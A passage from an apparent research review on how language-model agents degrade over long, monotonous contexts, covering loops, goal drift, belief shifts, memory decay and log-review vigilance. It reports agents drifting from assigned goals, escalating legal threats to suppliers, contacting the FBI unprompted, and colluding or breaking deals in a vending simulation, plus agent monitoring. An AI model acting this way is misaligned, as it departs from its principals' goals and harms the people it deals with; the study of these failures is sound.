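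Reinforcement learning on the button task reduced the smallest model's bias but did not remove it. With at most ten repeats in the list, the share of choices that went to the frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high with long series. An agent can also work out the right action and not take it. When Schmied and colleagues had the larger model calculate which button a near-optimal strategy would choose, 87% of its calculations were right. Even when it calculated correctly, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best one it had already tried 58% of the time. An agent that overlooks a visible record may similarly be failing to act on information it has.

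Hiding an agent's past actions does not seem to be a good remedy for repetition. In *LMAct* (2024), a test of models in games and navigation tasks, removing the models' own actions from the context lowered their scores in most cases, even though the paper notes that models are prone to repeat their previous action.

### Vending-Bench

If a filling context were the main cause of repetitive behaviour, agents should start to fail at about the time their context fills up. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this in *Vending-Bench* with a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order products by email, stock the machine and set prices over up to 2,000 messages. Its context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes.

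Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after the agent assumed that an order had arrived on its delivery date and then could not find the goods. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed a supplier every day, eventually shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI.

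The worst run of o3-mini is a clearer case of copying. The model began to write that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool. Each time, the program replied with the same request to continue, and the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, for about 1,300 messages. The repeated error resembles self-conditioning. The model's output also shows the opposite of habituation, since its response to an unchanging request persisted.

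Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its context became full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full after 51 days, but it sold products until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25, long before its context would have filled on day 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so we can conclude little from the correlation alone.

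Seven of the nine models kept selling after their contexts were full, so growing length can't have triggered their later failures. Repetition or earlier errors could still have caused them, because the content of a full context keeps changing and can become more uniform. Length may also still have hurt performance, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a context of 60,000 tokens than with a smaller one.

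All the models also used their tools less over time, and o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next day. This looks like a declining response to a recurring situation, but the averages fell partly because fewer runs were still going. An agent that believes its business has failed also has little reason to act.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, with an average final balance of $7,204, ahead of GPT-5.4 with $6,144. It also reports that the best models used their tools steadily throughout, which suggests that a long, monotonous task does not inevitably cause the decline seen in the original test. Epoch AI's page on the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about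 $63,000.

In a newer version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because competitors affect one another's sales. A final balance also can't show whether an agent looped. *AutoVend* (2026), another test of agents that run vending machines, warns that such outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

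### Detecting and preventing loops

A program that checks for repeated calls is a simple safeguard. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that converts the name and arguments of each call into a short code and compares it with the codes of the 20 most recent calls. It detects a stuck agent within three repetitions. Its developers added it after agents repeatedly tried to read a file that did not exist. Limits on the total number of steps were too crude to catch this pattern. Because the program ignores results, it would also flag an agent that rereads a changing file. OpenHands, another system for coding agents, flags a repeated action only after it has returned the same observation four times. Even this rule would need an exception for scheduled checks.

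Detecting a loop doesn't remove the agent's tendency to continue it. The table shows how several remedies affected Qwen3-8B in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Every row except the first involves a shortened history. Most figures come from a single set of 300 runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Method | Loop rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
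| Summary of older steps | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a list of actions already tried | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Older steps stored outside the context and retrieved when relevant | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Older steps deleted | 65.3% | 18.0% |
| Summary, with a reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% |
| Summary, with repeated calls blocked | 5.7% | 25.3% |
| Summary, after training | 6.1% | 25.9% |
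| Summary, after training and with repeated calls blocked | 1.3% | 27.7% |

How an agent's history is shortened clearly matters. Simply deleting old steps worked worst, and retrieving them when relevant worked better than summarizing them. Compressing later also helped, with a loop rate of 51.0% at a threshold of 8,192 tokens. Surprisingly, a list of past actions did not help, although a one-line record worked well when the experimenters wrote it. The summaries may have left out calls or results, or the agent may have overlooked one entry among many. A program could at least keep the list correct, like the exact reminders that restored the count in Serval's ledgers. Summaries can also preserve mistakes. In the Pokémon runs, false statements in the agent's goals and summaries sometimes took a very long time to correct.

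Of these remedies, only training clearly changed what the agent tried to do. With the blocker alone, Qwen3-8B still proposed repeating an earlier call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. After training, it did so in 14%. The blocker then caught most of the remaining repeats, so the two work well together when developers can retrain the model.

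## Changes in goals and beliefs over long, monotonous runs

A long, monotonous run might change an agent's goal or what it asserts, though an agent stuck in a loop may still have the goal it started with. Experimenters have to infer goals from the agent's choices and beliefs from its answers. Several studies report such changes, but most lack a control with varied content, so something other than repetition could have caused them.

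### From balancing to maximizing

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four very simple games. Each model played each 100-step game ten times. At every step, the model received the current numbers, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers. In one game, it harvested a resource that grows back. In another, it had to keep a level in a simulated body near a target, and a third had two such levels, independent of each other. In the last, it split at most ten units per step between two stocks.

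In the game with two levels, each unit the model consumes earns one point and raises the level by one. Random changes also lower the level by an average of one per step. Once the level is more than 10 above its target, the model loses ten points at every step for each unit above the target. A surplus unit earns its point only once, but the penalty repeats until the level has fallen. When the level is too high, the model only has to answer zero and wait for it to fall.

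In one run, GPT-4o mini had both levels close to their targets at step 41. It then kept adding to the second level, which finished 227 above its target of 100. In another run it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25 and so on, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level was almost 11,000 too high.

In the game with two stocks, the same units are worth less the larger a stock already is. Adding a units to a stock of size T earns

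log(1 + a/T) / log(1.01)

points. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first stock. At the last step this earned 0.9 points. The neglected stock would have returned 6.3 points for the same ten units, and the penalty for imbalance had reached 460 points per step.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures by reading the logs and published selected examples without a failure rate. They report that models often went wrong after tens of good steps, though some runs stayed good to the end. Both models mostly succeeded in the game with one level.

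Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations. The models may imitate their own recent actions, or they may fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain. Training may have rewarded a simple sum of several goals, which often makes it best to pursue only one. Finally, a long, monotonous run may shift the models' internal activations, an effect the researchers cautiously compare to stress, boredom or fatigue.

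The published logs fit imitation best. In one run, GPT-4o mini divided its units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then stayed at 0–10, even though its instructions said that balance would be rewarded. Each split up to 0–10 is the obvious continuation of the ones before it. In the run that ended 227 above the target, the model chose 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 for the second level from step 91 to step 98. A model that had adopted maximization as its goal would have no reason to count down.

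Monotony explains less, because the run that began with 5–5 had gone wrong within six steps, and the game with one level was just as long and nearly as repetitive as the one with two. Habituation to the penalty doesn't fit well either, because in the run that went wrong at step 42, both levels had been inside the penalty-free range for at least five steps. But no run had a varied history, so monotony may still contribute when a model has two goals to balance. Since the current numbers are enough to choose well, an experimenter could test this by stopping a run at the first overshoot and continuing it with the original history, with a varied history of the same length, and with no history.

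### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. In some runs, emails and news articles argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to change. In others, the agent had to pursue the other goal until a condition was met, such as the fund reaching a certain size, and then return to its own.

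Drift through action is

φ_b − φ_e

where φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, and φ_b is the same share in an undisturbed run. If these shares are 60% and 80%, the drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end, minus that share in an undisturbed run. Negative values count as zero.

Under pressure alone, agents with a plain instruction to maximize profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. A stricter prompt, which called profit the "one and only goal", greatly reduced this drift but did not prevent it when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing a temporary goal, and all four models drifted more when they pursued it for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

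To test whether length caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most agents then drifted much less, and making the message longer increased their drift only slightly. A context can evidently be very long and monotonous without causing much drift.

In another experiment, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with a sentence of random strings. Drift rose with the number of replaced replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. This suggests that agents match the pattern in their history more closely as it grows. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. An agent that copied the random strings would stop using its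 tools, and an agent that never invests gets the maximum drift score, so the experiment may have measured an inability to act more than a change of goal.

Neither experiment provides a varied control, which would require a history of the same length in which the agent pursues the temporary goal in many different ways.

Pattern-matching may also explain why agents given the strict prompt and no switch of goals mostly stayed on course. Arike and colleagues suggest that these agents were matching their own earlier, correct actions. If so, repetition would make an agent more likely to continue whatever it has been doing, whether right or wrong.

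### Drift from another agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulated fund. They scored the portfolio at each step, so that an agent could return to zero drift after a lapse:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5(S − M)/B

S is the amount invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the amount invested in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget. If 70% of the budget is in the first group and 30% is in the second, drift is 0.3.

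Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted from its assigned goal, while all the newer models showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue from a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently followed the assigned goal.

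A newer model's own 30 steps and GPT-4o mini's 30 steps are similarly repetitive but differ mainly in what the agent did. The comparison is almost the reverse of a control with varied steps, because it keeps the repetition and changes the repeated behaviour. Drift depended on which behaviour was repeated, so monotony alone can't be the cause. The evidence comes from one inherited history, with ten runs per model.

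Models can also continue their earlier behaviour after their instructions change. In one experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the experimenters then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet usually switched when it could reason.

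After a switch, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks, so some of the measured drift was not a change of goal. GPT-5 mini drifted under a weaker prompt but not when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Menon and colleagues also tested an emergency-room task and found that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

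### Beliefs after one-sided text

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety requests, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. The figure was 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Reading political texts of up to 80,000 words produced smaller shifts in answers to political questions: 27.2% in Grok 4 and 13.5% in GPT-5. The study had no control in which a model answered twice without a task in between, so some of these changes may be random.

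The experiments measured exposure to arguments, and no condition repeated the same text. Reading moved the models toward the politics of the text, which a general effect of length or monotony would not do. Longer reading increased the shift for two conservative books, but for two progressive books the shift came early or not at all. During persuasion, the models' stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while their tool choices changed more as the rounds continued. More text always meant more argument, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of argument.

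Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most closely related to each question. This did not consistently reduce the shift, and they conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. The results for Grok 4 are less clear. With conservative texts, the shift was 90% whether the model read the full text, the text with the 200 most relevant sentences masked, or only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text was apparently enough to produce it.

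A test of repetition would compare ten different arguments for one side, the same argument repeated ten times, and neutral text of equal length. Hu and colleagues' work on identical statements suggests that repeating one argument could change some answers but would never change others.

### Monotonous work and political opinions

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a 2026 newsletter article from Free Systems, describes an experiment that deals with monotonous work more directly. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarized a technical document for a simulated manager. In half the sessions, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave specific feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, each time saying only that it did not fully meet the requirements. The models then completed a survey of political attitudes.

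After the repeated rejections, the models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, by about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager had no large effect. But the sessions with rejections also had longer contexts and a manager who was plainly unfair, so repetition is only one possible cause. Two controls would help separate these causes: five revisions with a clear reason each time, and five different documents that the manager accepts.

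The article suggests that the models were role-playing. Human writing contains many complaints about pointless work under arbitrary bosses, and a model can continue such a story without a lasting change in its goals. In some texts, the models also showed awareness of being in a study. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future sessions. New models that read notes from the sessions with rejections gave more critical answers even though their own work was light, so a written note can carry the effect into a new context.

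### Memory that decays in different ways

An agent that works over many sessions usually keeps its memory outside the context, so what it asserts can change when its memory changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call this aging in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They tested six models and ten memory systems over 50 to 200 simulated sessions and periodically asked the agents about facts from earlier conversations. The table shows four kinds of loss over 50 sessions for agents using GPT-6 Luna.

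| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with an old value | Stored facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the original conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Memory that the model repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

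The ability to remember facts that never change decays separately from the ability to track facts that do. The consolidated memory lost nearly all the unchanged facts but kept the changed ones up to date. Searching the original conversations lost nothing from storage, but the agent gave outdated values for more than half of the changed facts.

Some of these errors could look like changes of belief. As similar entries accumulated, an agent that searched the original conversations increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, and it rarely answered that it didn't know. The correct value was still stored, but the search often missed it.

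To locate such errors, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions: with the agent's own memory and search, with a perfect search of that memory, and with the original evidence in the context. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75% with perfect search and to 90% with the original evidence, for example, poor search would account for 15 points of the loss, poor storage for another 15, and poor use of the evidence for the remaining 10.

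Zhu and colleagues' study has better controls than most of the others. They could vary the number of similar entries separately from the number of sessions, and they included questions about facts that never changed. But the simulated conversations were varied, so the study measures the effects of accumulation and similarity and provides little evidence about monotony.

### A user who only says "hi"

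Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes what happened in conversations where the user sent only the word "hi", again and again.

For about seven turns, the model expressed confusion and commented on the pattern. It then settled on a project, such as a story, a newsletter or a series of fun facts, and elaborated on it over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Some replies invited another "hi", and others tried to get the user to write something else. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi". In single tests of older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet warned that it would stop responding and then wrote "[No response]", while Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact for each number.

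Anthropic describes the model as choosing a way to entertain itself, and the shrinking replies might suggest boredom. A simpler explanation is that the model inferred it was talking to a script, or to someone who would send the same word whatever it wrote. The model's early comments on the pattern fit this explanation, and short replies make sense when replies don't affect the next message. The system card also reports that more capable models are better at telling real users' messages from imitations, although that test used coding sessions and imitations written by models. In-context copying could account for the last phase, because a few single-emoji replies make another more likely.

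The growth and later decline of the replies also resemble sensitization followed by habituation. Anthropic does not report a test of recovery or a control with varied greetings. The control could use equally uninformative greetings, such as "hello" and "good morning". To test for dishabituation, the user could ask an ordinary question once the replies have shrunk and then return to "hi". The experimenter could also tell the model at the start that the sender is a person practising typing. If the replies then stayed long, the model's inference that the sender was a script would better explain the original decline.

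## Noticing a rare event after a long routine

A model that reviews a log may read thousands of harmless records before it reaches one that matters. People who do this kind of work tend to miss more as time passes, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Explanations based on tiredness or a wandering mind can't apply to a language model, but others could.

### The vigilance decrement in people

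Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of this problem in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

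The break resembles a test of spontaneous recovery, and the telephone call a dishabituating stimulus. In the late 1960s Jane Mackworth proposed that habituation contributes to the decrement. Michael Posner later suggested that, when events come quickly, the brain gets worse at processing signals that resemble the repeated ones.

Detection can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion becomes stricter. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman (1979) proposed that the answer depends on the task. In one of his experiments, people heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing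 it with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms declined in both tasks at both speeds, as expected from a stricter criterion. Sensitivity declined only in the loudness task at 30 sounds a minute.

Later work challenged this account in opposite directions. See and colleagues (1995) analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority, including many where Parasuraman's account did not predict a fall. Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of these apparent losses of sensitivity reflect growing caution in tasks too easy to produce false alarms. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in words for other animals to provoke false alarms. That group's responses to these two kinds of word alone showed growing caution but no loss of sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed the argument,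 saying it ignores much of the earlier evidence, and the review makes the same criticism.

People may also lapse, meaning they stop attending for a moment and then guess. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large data set in a way that allowed for lapses, they no longer found evidence for lower sensitivity but did find evidence for lapses.

The human task most like reading a log is in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley. Every 1.5 seconds, people saw four three-digit readings and judged whether they came from a normal source or from one with a different average, which counted as a signal. One set in five was a signal. Between the first four minutes and the last four, people lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often when they lapsed, but they also estimated the readings more precisely.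 These changes partly cancelled out, so people's answers changed little. Vigilance may therefore decline less over time for numbers than for faint sounds and flashes.

### What could carry over to a model

A language model doesn't doze off or daydream, so explanations based on lapses or exhausted mental energy don't obviously apply to it. It also has no clock, so the speed of events has no obvious counterpart.

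Parasuraman's distinction between the two kinds of judgement could also apply to language models. A model can judge "disk 7, 93% full" from the record and its instructions, but it can recognize an unusually slow response only by comparing it with earlier ones. That comparison depends on retrieving the right information from many similar records, where interference is a known problem. A model reviewing logs might therefore decline more at detecting faults that require comparison than at detecting those it can judge from a single record, though none of the studies described here tests this.

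The most plausible explanation is a shift in criterion. Craig (1978) proposed that people start by expecting too many signals and gradually reduce their reports to match the true rate, and a reanalysis of 30 published studies supported this. A model could likewise infer from a thousand harmless records that the next one is probably harmless. Copying its own earlier "ok" answers would have the same effect.

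### Mao's study of rare failures

Mao looked for a similar effect in August 2026 by varying how often a tool failed. Three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) repeatedly called the same tool, which failed at one of eight rates from 0.2 to 0.0001. Mao expected explanations to get longer as failures became rarer and more surprising, then to collapse once failures were so rare that the models treated them as noise.

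When the models had to explain each failure immediately, the average explanation peaked at 28.4 words at a failure rate of 0.05. It then levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates rather than collapsing. Even the peak may be due to chance, because in a regression on 210 individual failures, the fitted curve did not differ significantly from a flat line (p = 0.81) and explained less than 1% of the variation in length.

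Mao concludes that the form of the request largely determines whether rarity appears to have an effect. Models asked to explain a whole group of trials at once wrote 32 to 43 words at every failure rate, and models that received no request wrote almost nothing.

The rarest rates are the ones that matter most for a log, and the evidence there is weakest. The main run had at most 50 trials for each combination of model and condition. At a failure rate of 0.001, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 trials is

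(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ = 0.95

None of the 90 combinations at the three rarest rates produced a failure, so Mao did a second run that guaranteed one failure per combination. In this run, a program wrote most of the history, and the models read a note about 1,000 to 10,000 supposed earlier successes rather than that many actual calls. Common and rare failures also came from different procedures, so any difference in how the models handled them could be due to rarity, the procedure, or both.

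The study does not measure detection. The closest evidence is Mao's reading of the explanations from the second run. When the models had to notice the failure themselves and explain it at once, Qwen3-8B described the faulty result correctly but called it normal in two of three cases, while Llama-3.1-8B called it unusual in two of three. When the program announced the failure, all three models called it unusual every time. Three cases per model are very few, but they illustrate why length is a poor substitute for detection, because a model can describe a fault at length without reporting it as a fault.

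### Judging many items in one context

People who use language models to label text often put many items in one prompt to save money. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 1,000 items per prompt. Most models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with 25 to 100 items, according to a summary by Xie and Alanwar in *Judged in Company* (2026).

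Average accuracy can hide changes in individual decisions, because new errors may replace old ones. Xie and Alanwar had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 online comments for harm and grade 2,000 student answers. The models judged each item alone and in several random batches of 25. Moving an item to a different batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, although the models ranked the items about as well as before. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4% of decisions. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, moving an item to a different batch changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

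Some models also flagged fewer comments when they judged them in batches than when they judged them one at a time. Gemma-4's rate fell from 49% to 31%, and Granite's fell from 59% to 43%. Both ranked the comments slightly better in batches, which suggests a stricter criterion rather than lower sensitivity. The rate fell by 9 to 17 percentage points in three of the four larger models but rose slightly in Qwen3-4B. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but the comments were varied and the models flagged about half of them when judging one at a time, so such a shift can occur without a monotonous context or a rare target.

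The model's earlier verdicts caused part of the effect. Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before a decision and replaced their earlier verdicts with those from another batch, which changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the other items' text while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Removing a log reviewer's earlier answers would therefore probably not make its decisions independent of the surrounding records. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed model judges a single random score as if it were a genuine earlier one, and reports that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

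Batching can also make a model more willing to select items when targets are rare. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models choose relevant papers for five literature reviews, either one at a time or in batches of 20. In the four reviews where 3% to 17% of the papers were relevant, batching led Llama-3.3-70B to include 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points more of the papers. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, it included 25 points fewer. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may move toward including a moderate share of every batch. GPT-5-mini showed this pattern less clearly.

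In one review where 3.5% of the papers were relevant, batching changed 101 decisions from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those changes were correct. Telling the models the true share of relevant papers did little to correct this, and it changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions. If a log reviewer behaved the same way, it would raise false alarms in the many batches that contain no fault.

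GPT-4.1 also became less cautious in the memory test by Cao and colleagues, growing more likely to call a pair old. It was about as likely to call a new pair old after answering "old" as after answering "new", so copying its latest answer doesn't explain the shift. However, half of the pairs were old, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat a rare target. These studies give no reason to assume that a model will err in the same direction as a person on a long watch, who usually reports less and less.

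### Anomalies in long logs

Anomaly detection is one of the most common uses of language models in log research. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) reviewed 145 papers on log analysis, and about two thirds of the work concerned anomaly detection or parsing, which turns raw messages into structured records. They note that the most informative events are often rare and buried among background messages.

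Rare events can be harder to find in long inputs. Hida and colleagues cite a study by Fagerberg and colleagues in which GPT-5-mini found relevant papers at a steady rate in batches of up to about 150 to 200, but did much worse in larger ones. According to research from May 2026, frontier models used as classifiers miss more of what they are meant to flag after very long benign activity, and periodic reminders partly correct this. That research did not separate the effects of length and repetition, so it can't show whether the models habituated. Reminders may not always help, since there were many more errors in Serval's ledger task after the rules were repeated.

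### Ten events in 100,000 records

Even a reviewer that never gets worse faces a hard choice when events are rare. Suppose a log has 100,000 records and 10 are real faults. This rate is realistic for security work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

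The reviewer in the earlier signal detection example flags 95% of faults and 5% of harmless records (d′ = 3.29, c = 0). With the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion (c = 1.45), it would flag 58% of faults and 0.1% of harmless records.

| | Lenient criterion (c = 0) | Strict criterion (c = 1.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, on average | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Faults missed, on average | 0.5 | 4.2 |
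| False alarms | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Time to check all alerts, at one minute each | 83 hours | Under 2 hours |

The lenient criterion finds 3.7 more faults but produces 4,900 more false alarms, or about 1,300 for each additional fault. In practice, it may not find more faults, because so many false alarms can lead people to miss real ones. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts who receive too many alerts skim them or suppress whole categories, which creates blind spots.

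Neither criterion is correct in itself. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the earlier formula for the best criterion gives

c = ln(99,990/10) / 3.29 = 2.80

At this setting the reviewer finds only about one of the ten faults and raises almost no false alarms. The strict criterion in the table is best if a miss is about 86 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lenient one is best if a miss is 9,999 times as bad. Instructions to a log reviewer should therefore state how bad a miss is, because if all errors count equally, the model does best by flagging almost nothing. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, since a reviewer that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

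Only greater sensitivity reduces both misses and false alarms. With a d′ of 5, a reviewer could find 95% of the faults with about 40 false alarms.

### One long context, batches or fewer records

How a developer divides the log affects both cost and what the model can find. Suppose each record has 30 tokens, the instructions have 1,000, and the log contains 400 kinds of record.

| Method | Tokens the model reads | What it may miss |
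|---|---|---|
| One long context | 3.0 million | Faults late in the log or hidden among similar records |
| 1,000 batches of 100 records | 4.0 million | Patterns that span batches |
| One record at a time | 103 million | Every pattern that involves more than one record |
| One example of each kind | 13,000 | Unusual counts, times or values |

Only a single long context lets the model see every record together, but even a million tokens would hold only a third of this log. A single long context also exposes the model to every cause of decline at once, including copying, interference and length.

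Short independent batches limit all of these, because each batch starts without the earlier records and answers. Batching uses slightly more tokens, but a larger drawback is that 60 failed logins spread over 30 batches may look harmless in each one. A program can reduce this problem by counting such events across the whole log and adding the totals to each batch.

Records in the same batch can still influence one another. For ambiguous items, Xie and Alanwar recommend putting one item in each prompt, and storing and reusing the computation for the instructions to avoid most of the extra processing. Voting is a poor substitute. When they had the models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, this required nine times the computation and still left more than half of the disagreements between batches.

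Some findings depend on comparisons across a whole data set. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing agent 220 times on synthetic company documents. Monitors that used rules and statistics, not language models, produced 10,453 findings and classed 243 as critical. Of these, 220 came from a fault in the test setup, which had counted hidden system files as missing documents. The other 23 came from a monitor that compared each run with all the others, which a reviewer that saw one run at a time could not have done.

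The same experiment shows the appeal of deduplication, which means merging near-identical records before review. One monitor produced 10,057 of the findings, about 46 per run, all from a single known defect. Merging them would have left one finding to read. The 220 spurious critical findings would also have become one, which a person could have checked and dismissed.

Deduplication removes the repetition, so it should help whether a decline comes from habituation, copying or interference. It also makes faults less rare. If each of the ten faults in the example is its own kind, they make up 2.5% of the 400 kinds, and a reviewer that flags 5% of harmless records raises about 20 false alarms instead of 5,000. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because unusual but harmless records make up a larger share of what remains.

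The main risk of deduplication is that it merges a fault with routine records. It usually relies on templates, such as "disk _, _% full", and Ma and colleagues note that the boundary between template and value is often unclear. If a program treats the last word of "backup finished" and "backup failed" as a value, it puts both records in one group, and the model may receive only the successful example. Merging also hides a backup that never ran, or a harmless message that suddenly appears a thousand times. The program should keep the count, times and range of values for each group, and list rare values separately.

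### Planted test events

None of these methods measures how many faults the reviewer misses, because people normally check only what it flags. A developer can estimate this by planting known faults. If the developer plants 100 and the reviewer finds 58, the detection rate for faults of that kind is about 58%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Planting harmless records that resemble faults measures false alarms in the same way. Placing both at different points in the log would show whether the reviewer gets worse as it reads.

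Planting faults can change the behaviour being tested. In the example, 100 planted faults would raise the share of faults from 0.01% to 0.11%. When Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of targets between 2% and 36%, people made more hits and more false alarms as targets became more common. A model that adapts in the same way would catch a larger share of faults in the test than in ordinary use. If the planted faults are unrealistic, the model might also treat the task as a test. Someone also has to remove every planted fault before anyone acts on the results.

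With a model, unlike a person, a developer can avoid most of this by testing on a copy. Copying 100 of the 1,000 batches and planting one fault in each copy would add about 10% to the cost and leave the real review unchanged. This measures how well the model detects faults within a batch, but not how well it detects patterns that span several.

In the auditing experiment, Boston and colleagues planted one known error in each of 100 sets of documents and compared the agent's findings with those from clean versions of the same sets. The findings were indistinguishable because the agent's more basic defects had masked every planted error. The 10,453 findings alone would not have revealed this masking.
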